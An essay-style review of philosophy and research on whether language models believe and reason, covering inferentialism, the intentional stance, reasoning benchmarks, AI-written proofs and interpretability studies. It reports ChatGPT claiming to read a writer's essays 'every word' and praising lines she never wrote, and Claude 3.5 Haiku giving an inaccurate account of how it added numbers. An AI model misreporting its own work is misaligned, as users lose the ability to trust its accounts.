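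Block's version is less vulnerable to this objection, because the role he had in mind connects what a thinker perceives to what she does. But a text-only model doesn't perceive or do anything in a straightforward sense, so Block's version does little to support the case for such a model. It would better support the case for a model with a camera and a robot arm. Millière and Buckner also point out that Block was unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps determine it.

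### Giving and asking for reasons

A model might go from "key" to "lock" only because the words often occur together, whereas a person who infers that a key fits some lock can be right or wrong to do so. The philosopher Robert Brandom makes this difference central to his theory of meaning. He agrees that inference is enough for meaning, but he treats it as a social practice with norms. One of his examples is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things. It may be as reliable as a person, but it lacks the concept of red because it doesn't treat the squawk as a reason for anything else or as ruling anything out.

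For Brandom, someone who asserts that a key is from the blue ring undertakes a commitment. If she also accepts that all the keys on that ring open doors on the third floor, she is committed to saying that this one does, and she isn't entitled to say that it doesn't. If anyone challenges her, she owes them a reason. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game.

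Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think this theory suits language models. Brandom explains the content of thoughts through the norms of language, so they can apply his theory without deciding whether models have intentions or other mental states. They think models get norms from training on human preferences. One of their arguments is weak, however. They reject the view that a sentence's meaning consists in its truth conditions because it would imply that models' outputs are meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This won't persuade sceptics who already believe the outputs are meaningless.

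A sceptic can also use Brandom's theory against models. A model that draws the right inferences does more than the parrot, but it may not have committed itself to anything. Suppose it says that a key is from the blue ring, then denies this in a new conversation. If it keeps no record of the first conversation, it can't defend or withdraw what it said there. Preference training doesn't obviously help, because it is close to how one would train a parrot. Raters pick the better of two answers without having to challenge either or give a reason.

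Within a single conversation, though, a model can respond to a challenge, offer a reason and take back a claim, and developers can give it a record of earlier conversations. Adults also treat small children as committed to what they say before the children fully understand what a commitment is, and this may be part of how children learn. Brandom would still want the model itself to keep track of other speakers' commitments. We could test this by giving it a long argument in which one of several speakers retracts a claim, then asking what each speaker is still entitled to say. Success would show that the model can track commitments, though perhaps not that it has any of its own.

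### The intentional stance

Dennett's account of belief is much less demanding. He describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We could study its circuits, find out how its designers meant it to work, or assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out its best move. The third method is usually the easiest, and Dennett calls it the intentional stance. He thinks a system has beliefs and desires in the same sense that people do if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

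Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a similar approach, drawing on Dennett and the pragmatist Richard Rorty. They argue that nobody can observe another person's understanding, and that we attribute it because this lets us predict people without knowing what their brains are doing. They would ask when it is reasonable to think of a model as understanding, instead of whether it "really" understands.

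The answer may have changed as models improved. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether we can predict a model's outputs by supposing that a single set of beliefs lies behind them. This approach wasn't necessarily useful for early models, but highly capable ones were coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well. The tests covered one-off decisions, not longer tasks. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that a model believes anything.

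A sceptic might object that attributing beliefs to something can yield useful predictions even if it has none. Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will do in the next chapter from what he believes and wants, but the book has no beliefs. Dennett could answer that a model can respond to questions its makers never considered, while a book can't respond to questions its author never considered. But Block's machine would respond sensibly to any question, so by this standard it would have beliefs too.

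Dennett can reply that no such machine could exist, and that anything real we can predict this way must be organised to process information flexibly. That is probably true, but then what matters is the internal organisation, and successful predictions are only evidence of it. That evidence is weaker for a system trained on text by people who had beliefs, because the system might reproduce the patterns in their writing without sharing their beliefs.

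### Taking ordinary descriptions literally

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that models like ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend. They leave consciousness aside, and they call their approach "evidential, not functionalist", since it doesn't start from a theory of what mental states are. As Millière and Buckner present it, the argument is roughly this:

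1. We can reliably tell when people answer questions, and by the same everyday standards language models answer questions too.
2. Answering a question makes sense as an action only if one has beliefs and intentions.
3. So our reasons for thinking that models answer questions are also reasons for thinking that they have beliefs and intentions.

We may not be speaking literally when we say that a model finds or answers something. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that GPT-5 "found" him almost a dozen camps for his children. We also say that a medical test found something, without thinking that the test was looking for it. Stone and Stojnić agree that a model's sentences have their ordinary meanings and can be true, but they don't think this requires the model to have beliefs or intentions. If they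 are right, a model could answer a question in the sense of producing a true and relevant sentence, and step 2 would be false of such answers.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that we should take talk of a model's mental states literally unless someone offers a more plausible way to understand it. If we had corresponded for years with a pen pal who seemed to have interests and a coherent view of the world, we would assume they had a mind, and learning that the pen pal was a machine wouldn't by itself show that we were wrong. They accept the literal reading only as a starting point that further evidence could overturn, and they are much more cautious about attributing consciousness than belief.

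Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that shows how easily ordinary descriptions can be wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written, but it hadn't retrieved the essays. Judging by the conversation alone, many people would at first have said that it was reading them.

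Cappelen and Dever can point out that people also pretend to have read things, and that pretending requires beliefs and intentions. So the example doesn't refute them, but it shows that conversation can be poor evidence of which mental acts took place. Block's machine raises the same problem, since it answers questions by everyday standards. Cappelen and Dever can reply that discovering its lookup table would remove our reasons for thinking it has beliefs. That reply is sensible, but it means that even an argument from ordinary descriptions depends on how the system works.

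### Representing and acting

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions for belief and desire in existing theories. They divide the question into whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act.

"Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, argues that there is strong evidence that large language models have internal representations. It takes five conditions from different theories of representation: an internal state should carry information about something, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and owe its function to a process of selection such as evolution or training. The paper argues that models meet all five, relying largely on studies of networks' internal states.

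Some findings weaken the functionalist case for reasoning in language models. Models that have learned that A is B can fail to recognise that B is A, and a network trained on the board game Othello seems to choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are very complex and depend heavily on context. This reply could excuse almost any failure. If a state represents Alice as Bob's sister but doesn't help the model answer who Bob's sister is, it doesn't play much of the role of a belief.

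They are less confident about action. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that nothing can have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. On this view, a system that never acted to achieve anything would have no desires or beliefs, and so no premises to reason from.

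Producing text can be a way of acting. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Coding agents provide better evidence of acting through text, because they break a request into smaller goals, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what they believe about the code and what they want it to do.

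Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, though people get many of theirs from others too. Many agents remember nothing from one session to the next, and training may have left them with a patchwork of tendencies and no clear priorities among their goals.

They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, its behaviour is hard to explain by any lasting goal. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a separate agent, one that wants to beat you at chess and another that wants to write you a poem. This could explain differences between conversations, but not why a model would change its aims for no good reason in the middle of one.

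They also suggest that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, and that the model may not believe everything it says. Almost any behaviour would fit this explanation unless we say in advance what would please the user. We could test it by rewording a question while keeping the user's apparent wishes the same. If the answers still varied, the desire to please wouldn't explain that variation.

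Grace Helton's theory of belief raises another difficulty. She argues that someone who believes something must be able to change her mind when given strong evidence against it, but a released model's weights normally stay fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still revise its answers within a conversation when it receives new information. On their view, it could have temporary beliefs in its current activity, even if what its weights store doesn't count as belief.

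They expect the question to be easier for philosophers such as Fodor, who identify beliefs with internal representations that play the right role. Researchers can inspect all of a model's internal states, while its behaviour provides much less evidence than a person's does. To count as beliefs, a model's representations would still have to guide its behaviour consistently across prompts.

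## What performance on reasoning tasks shows

A language model that can work out the cost of a phone call should still get the answer right when someone changes the caller's name. Researchers often test models for this kind of consistency, because a high score doesn't show how a model got its answers.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the ability the testers want to measure. A student who has seen the exam in advance may perform well without being competent, and a good mathematician with a fever may perform badly. Millière and Buckner therefore treat any score, high or low, as evidence about competence that further facts can overturn.

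Contamination happens when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training text. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports a possible sign of it in results on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because their training text included more of the 2024 questions.

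A model can also rely on shallow cues. If nearly every school problem containing "how many are left" calls for subtraction, a model can do well by subtracting whenever those words appear. To find out whether a model has memorised answers or relies on cues, researchers alter the questions so that neither method works.

### Changing the names and adding a clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on variations of questions from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They showed the models eight worked examples before giving them the new questions.

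They also made some of the questions harder. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount for bills over $10.

The best-known test in GSM-Symbolic adds a clause to a maths problem that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models tested.

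| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the best models' scores. Still, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected to the statistics because they treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, although 100 questions give only a rough estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that if their critics' assumptions are right, the differences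 aren't statistically significant.

The effect of the irrelevant clause is too large to dismiss in this way. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by about 15. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question, without the clause, usually didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models probably match questions to patterns in their training text instead of reasoning formally.

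Pattern matching plausibly explains the mistake about the kiwis, but it fits o1-preview's scores less well. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that if models only match patterns, their scores should fall faster and faster as questions get longer. But o1-preview scored slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the ordinary ones.

Some of the added clauses also aren't clearly irrelevant. One GSM-Symbolic question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming that nobody would mention the donation unless it mattered. That person would have misread the question but reasoned correctly from their reading of it. The mistake about the kiwis is harder to excuse this way. *Robust Reasoning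 Benchmark* (April 2026) warns that tests of this kind can make a question ambiguous, and it avoids the problem by scrambling the text and telling the model how to unscramble it.

These scores come from 2024 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so a high score by a 2026 model could result from contamination, and a fair test would need new clauses. Recent studies have found related weaknesses. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling the clauses of a logic problem significantly lowered models' performance, although the clauses' order makes no logical difference. Højer had proposed measuring this kind of sensitivity.

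*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) returned to GSM-Symbolic to compare several ways of using a model. Having the model write a program for a computer to run was the least robust. Since the computer does the arithmetic correctly, this result suggests that the mistakes happen earlier, when the model turns the word problem into equations.

### The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple that included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time. They chose four puzzles:

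- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers on a line that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
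- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern in as few moves as possible.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" turned on, and compared them with versions that answer more directly. On the smallest puzzles the direct versions did as well or better. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds almost always failed. As the thinking models approached that size, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models haven't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

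In the Tower of Hanoi, size has a dramatic effect on the length of the answer. To move N discs, you have to move the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. If T(N) is the smallest number of moves, then

T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The method stays the same, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves that a model has to write down without a mistake.

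Suppose a model gets each move right 99.3 per cent of the time, however many discs there are. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that writing a move takes about ten tokens. We can then work out how long each answer is and how likely it is to be perfect:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 17% |
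| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | less than 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

This imaginary model would solve most puzzles with five discs and hardly any with nine. In Apple's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 similarly solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with eight discs and almost none with nine. A small, constant rate of error could produce a sudden collapse in the score, so a collapse needn't mean that a model has suddenly stopped reasoning.

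*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by keeping the number of discs at ten and asking models for more and more of the opening moves. The discs had random labels so that a model couldn't repeat a memorised solution. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve that small accumulating errors would produce. This explanation also fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that models given the algorithm for solving the puzzle still failed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out a method rather than finding one.

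But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve discs, but only after more than 100 moves with ten. Extra discs seem to make even the early moves harder for it. Random token sampling doesn't fully explain the errors either, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed at eight discs when the researchers made it always choose the most probable token. *LEAD* (2026) has models write down each move and the resulting position, so that researchers can distinguish a bad choice of move from a failure to keep track of the discs.

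### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, blames the design of the experiment. Apple's team let the models write at most 64,000 tokens, far too few for fifteen discs. In another person's replication, a model's output ended early with a note that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The program is also a standard exercise, so the models may have memorised it.

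Output limits are a good explanation of failures with thirteen or more discs, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles. But models start to fail at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles with up to eight discs and found that no answers were cut short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight discs. This avoided the output limit, but errors could still accumulate because one wrong move made the whole attempt fail.

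Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because they involved six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles but replied that their models had mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. They suspect that the training data contained few examples of it, which would explain why the models failed at it but could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

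When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with two-person boats and reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which requires nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. In a four-person boat, one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, but with a three-person boat, very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

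Long tasks remain difficult for newer models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each event must cause the next. On thirteen-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth of what it scored on short ones. When it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, its score fell much less.

### Comparing models with people

Most people would make a mistake if they tried to write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason. People also make mistakes on much shorter problems, depending on what the problems are about.

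The best-known example is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the task is to catch underage drinkers, although the logic is the same.

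Similarly, people tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine to many people, but the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too. Psychologists call these effects of subject matter on reasoning "content effects."

Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave language models both kinds of problem, along with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. As Millière and Buckner report, the models showed content effects much like people's. They were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one, and they made similar mistakes when the two conflicted. They were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

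People make the same mistakes as models on the Wason selection task, so anyone who thinks these mistakes prove that models don't reason would have to conclude that people don't reason either. But models and people could make the same mistakes for different reasons. People wrote the training text, so a model could have picked up their errors from it without sharing the process that produced them. It would be more informative to compare what people and models do after a mistake. Someone who learns why she should have turned over the card showing 7 can apply the point to cards about something else, and we could check whether a model does so too.

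### Hard problems in 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps private, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems in at least one of two runs. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98 per cent and calls the tier saturated, meaning that it has become so easy for the strongest models that it no longer separates them.

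Contamination is a worry because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't. The difference could be chance, but contamination would tend to produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see. If Astra's 98 per cent covers the withheld problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them. The tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the organisation found errors affecting two Tier 4 problems and had to regrade some answers.

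Another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The lower score alone would have understated what the model could do, just as a test would understate a forgetful person's ability if she could not keep her working.

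### Proofs that nobody had written

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they belong to 372 groups of related results. OpenAI selected them after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

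Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematics manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the Lean file. Mathematicians still have to confirm that these match what the manuscript claims, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that they must also judge whether the result is significant.

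The other manuscripts are much less certain. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, and it revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings, and nobody has yet confirmed the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

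A new proof is good evidence against one sceptical explanation, that the model found the answer in its training text. This does sometimes happen. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that the owner of a website about the problems didn't know of. But if a problem was open and the proof is correct, the model can't have copied the proof, because nobody had written it. Block's lookup machine could produce such a proof only if its programmers had already solved the problem.

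The model could still have borrowed the important ideas. When OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A sceptic can also object that the model only recombines techniques from its training text, but mathematicians recombine known techniques too, and a long proof is valid only if its steps fit together. A model that regularly produces long, valid proofs seems to meet Buckner's lower bound for inference, which requires a flexible procedure that carries over to new cases.

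We could judge this better if OpenAI also published the problems that the model failed to solve, as Sutherland has asked it to. A success rate would help show how much the model relies on making many attempts and discarding the bad ones.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to follow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. This doesn't make the proof wrong, but it matters more on a view like Brandom's, where someone who makes a claim must be able to give others reasons for it.

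New proofs are weaker evidence about whether a model meets the three requirements in the argument from intentionality. Lean checks symbols by their form alone, so Searle could hand a valid proof of any theorem, however original, out of the Chinese room without knowing what it was about. Still, mathematics is a difficult case for a sceptic who requires grounding, because people can't see or touch prime numbers either, and they learn much of what they know about them from proofs.

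A correct proof also can't show whether the model was aiming at truth or only at passing the check. If the model had marked some steps as doubtful in the manuscripts without Lean proofs, and those steps turned out to contain most of the errors, we would have some evidence that it was trying to get the mathematics right. Even that wouldn't show that the result mattered to it, since the bored logician produced a correct proof without caring whether the theorem was true.

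## What has been found inside the models

A language model could reach a correct answer by many different processes, and one way to find out which it used is to look inside it. Researchers can read and change every number the network computes, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but it is hard to work out what those numbers do.

### Probes and interventions

As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Suppose the sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that gets this right may keep some record of whether the subject is singular or plural.

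To look for such a record, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the subject's number. Millière and Buckner call this the information condition, one of two conditions a state must meet to count as representing something.

The use condition requires the information to guide what the model does. A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output, just as a passenger may be able to tell a car's speed from how much the mirror shakes, though the shaking doesn't help drive the car. Researchers test for use with a causal intervention: they change an internal state and check whether the output changes as expected. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about number from a model's activations, and the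 model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A more precise intervention changes the information instead of erasing it, as when a researcher corrects a state from "plural" to "singular" and the model then writes the right verb.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and turn over any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". The lists did not describe the board or the rules. The network learned to produce mostly legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

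Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. This alone doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board. Its activations might record only the moves, and the probes might have learned the rules during their own training and used them to work out the board.

The researchers tested this by altering the activations so that they represented one square as a different colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal in the actual game. This worked even for boards that no series of legal moves can produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

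Even so, the network seems to choose its moves with many narrow rules, which sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. Millière and Buckner also see no evidence that it uses its board to try out moves several turns ahead.

Othello-GPT is a toy model that only continues Othello games, so it shows what this type of network can learn from lists of symbols, but not what any chatbot has learned. Among the accounts of inference, it best supports Buckner's lower bound, which allows rough rules. Its large collection of narrow rules gives much less support to accounts that require one procedure for every subject.

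### Keeping track of variables

Another toy model did learn a general procedure. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small network from scratch on short computer programs. A program might contain the lines k = 2, b = 7, j = k and w = j, and the network would have to give the value of w. The answer is 2, because w equals j, j equals k, and k equals 2. The actual programs had 17 lines and chains of up to four steps, along with other chains that were irrelevant to the answer. The letters and digits varied from program to program, so learning what w usually equals wouldn't have helped the network.

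The network improved in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer is always a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then started giving the number in the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent because the longer chains tended to start near the top. Eventually it answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly.

To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran the network on a program and on a copy whose chain began with a different number. They then transferred activations from the second run into the first, one place at a time. Wherever a transfer changed the answer to the new number, the network must have been holding the value there. This let them follow the number from line to line, though it was harder to trace at the later steps of the longest chains. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, handled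 both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network repeated one operation rather than learning a separate one for each step.

Wu and colleagues also found that the network stored variable names and numbers in separate parts of its activations. Their intervention succeeded 92 per cent of the time when they swapped only the part for numbers, and 87 per cent when they swapped only the part for names.

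Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of non-content-specific computation, since the network follows the chain the same way whatever the letters and numbers. They leave open whether it makes bare inferential transitions, which need sentence-like states and a built-in logical rule. The network plausibly has such a rule, because the step from "w equals j" and "j equals 2" to "w equals 2" is valid, and a procedure that always takes it will never go from truths to a falsehood. It is less clear whether two separate parts of a list of numbers are enough like the words of a sentence.

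The network also kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it usually still copied the number from there, and it used the general procedure only where the shortcut would fail. So the network both follows a rule and uses a shortcut, and a correct answer doesn't show which it used.

Models trained on ordinary text seem to have learned a related skill, marking which things in a text go together. Wu and colleagues describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found this in every sufficiently large model they studied from two families, Pythia and LLaMA. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, such a model attaches one tag to "Alice" and "Paris" and another to "Bob" and "Rome". The tags still worked when Feng and Steinhardt moved them from one task to another. A reasoner has to keep track of who lives where to draw the right conclusion about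 Alice, though doing so isn't yet inference.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked inside language models for a logical procedure. They studied syllogisms, arguments such as "All roses are flowers, all flowers need water, so all roses need water." The middle term, "flowers", links the two premises and has to drop out of the conclusion. They identified a circuit, a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour, that suppresses the middle term. Their interventions indicated that this circuit was necessary and sufficient for completing the syllogisms, at least for the forms that a model got right 60 per cent of the time or more. They found similar patterns in different model families.

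A system that only suppressed the middle term might still reason invalidly, concluding from "All roses are plants" and "All tulips are plants" that all roses are tulips. To show that the circuit implements a logical rule, we would need evidence that it also distinguishes invalid arguments like this one from valid ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that other attention heads, which encode common knowledge, partly interfere with the process. According to Millière and Buckner, this knowledge can override the circuit, particularly when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. The studies of believable but invalid arguments showed that people make similar mistakes.

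If a model makes errors because something interferes with a rule it has, the attention heads that carry common knowledge are a plausible source of the interference. An experimenter could switch them off and check whether the model then accepts valid arguments with absurd conclusions. If it did, that would be good reason to think its earlier mistakes were failures to apply a procedure it already had.

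### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's study of one of its own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers used it to trace which features influenced which, then tested the results by intervening on Claude itself.

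Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

The interventions supported the two-step path:

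- When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the features for Texas hardly changed, but the model no longer named a capital.
- When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This comes close to the functionalist's definition of working something out, in which two separate internal states together produce a result that neither would produce alone. It is weaker evidence for computation that doesn't depend on specific content. The model has memorised that Austin is the capital of Texas and Sacramento the capital of California, but the way it combines a US state with a request for its capital seems to be general.

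Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to plan, which nobody has shown Othello-GPT doing. When it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. It often changed the rest of the line to lead up to that word. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

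### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths. One estimates the size of the sum and gets roughly 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and uses a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. At school, most people learn instead to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

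When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the features again for this longer exchange and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add in some other way. This is a problem for the claim that the model makes rich inferential transitions, which a thinker is disposed to endorse, because the model endorsed a good method that it had not used.

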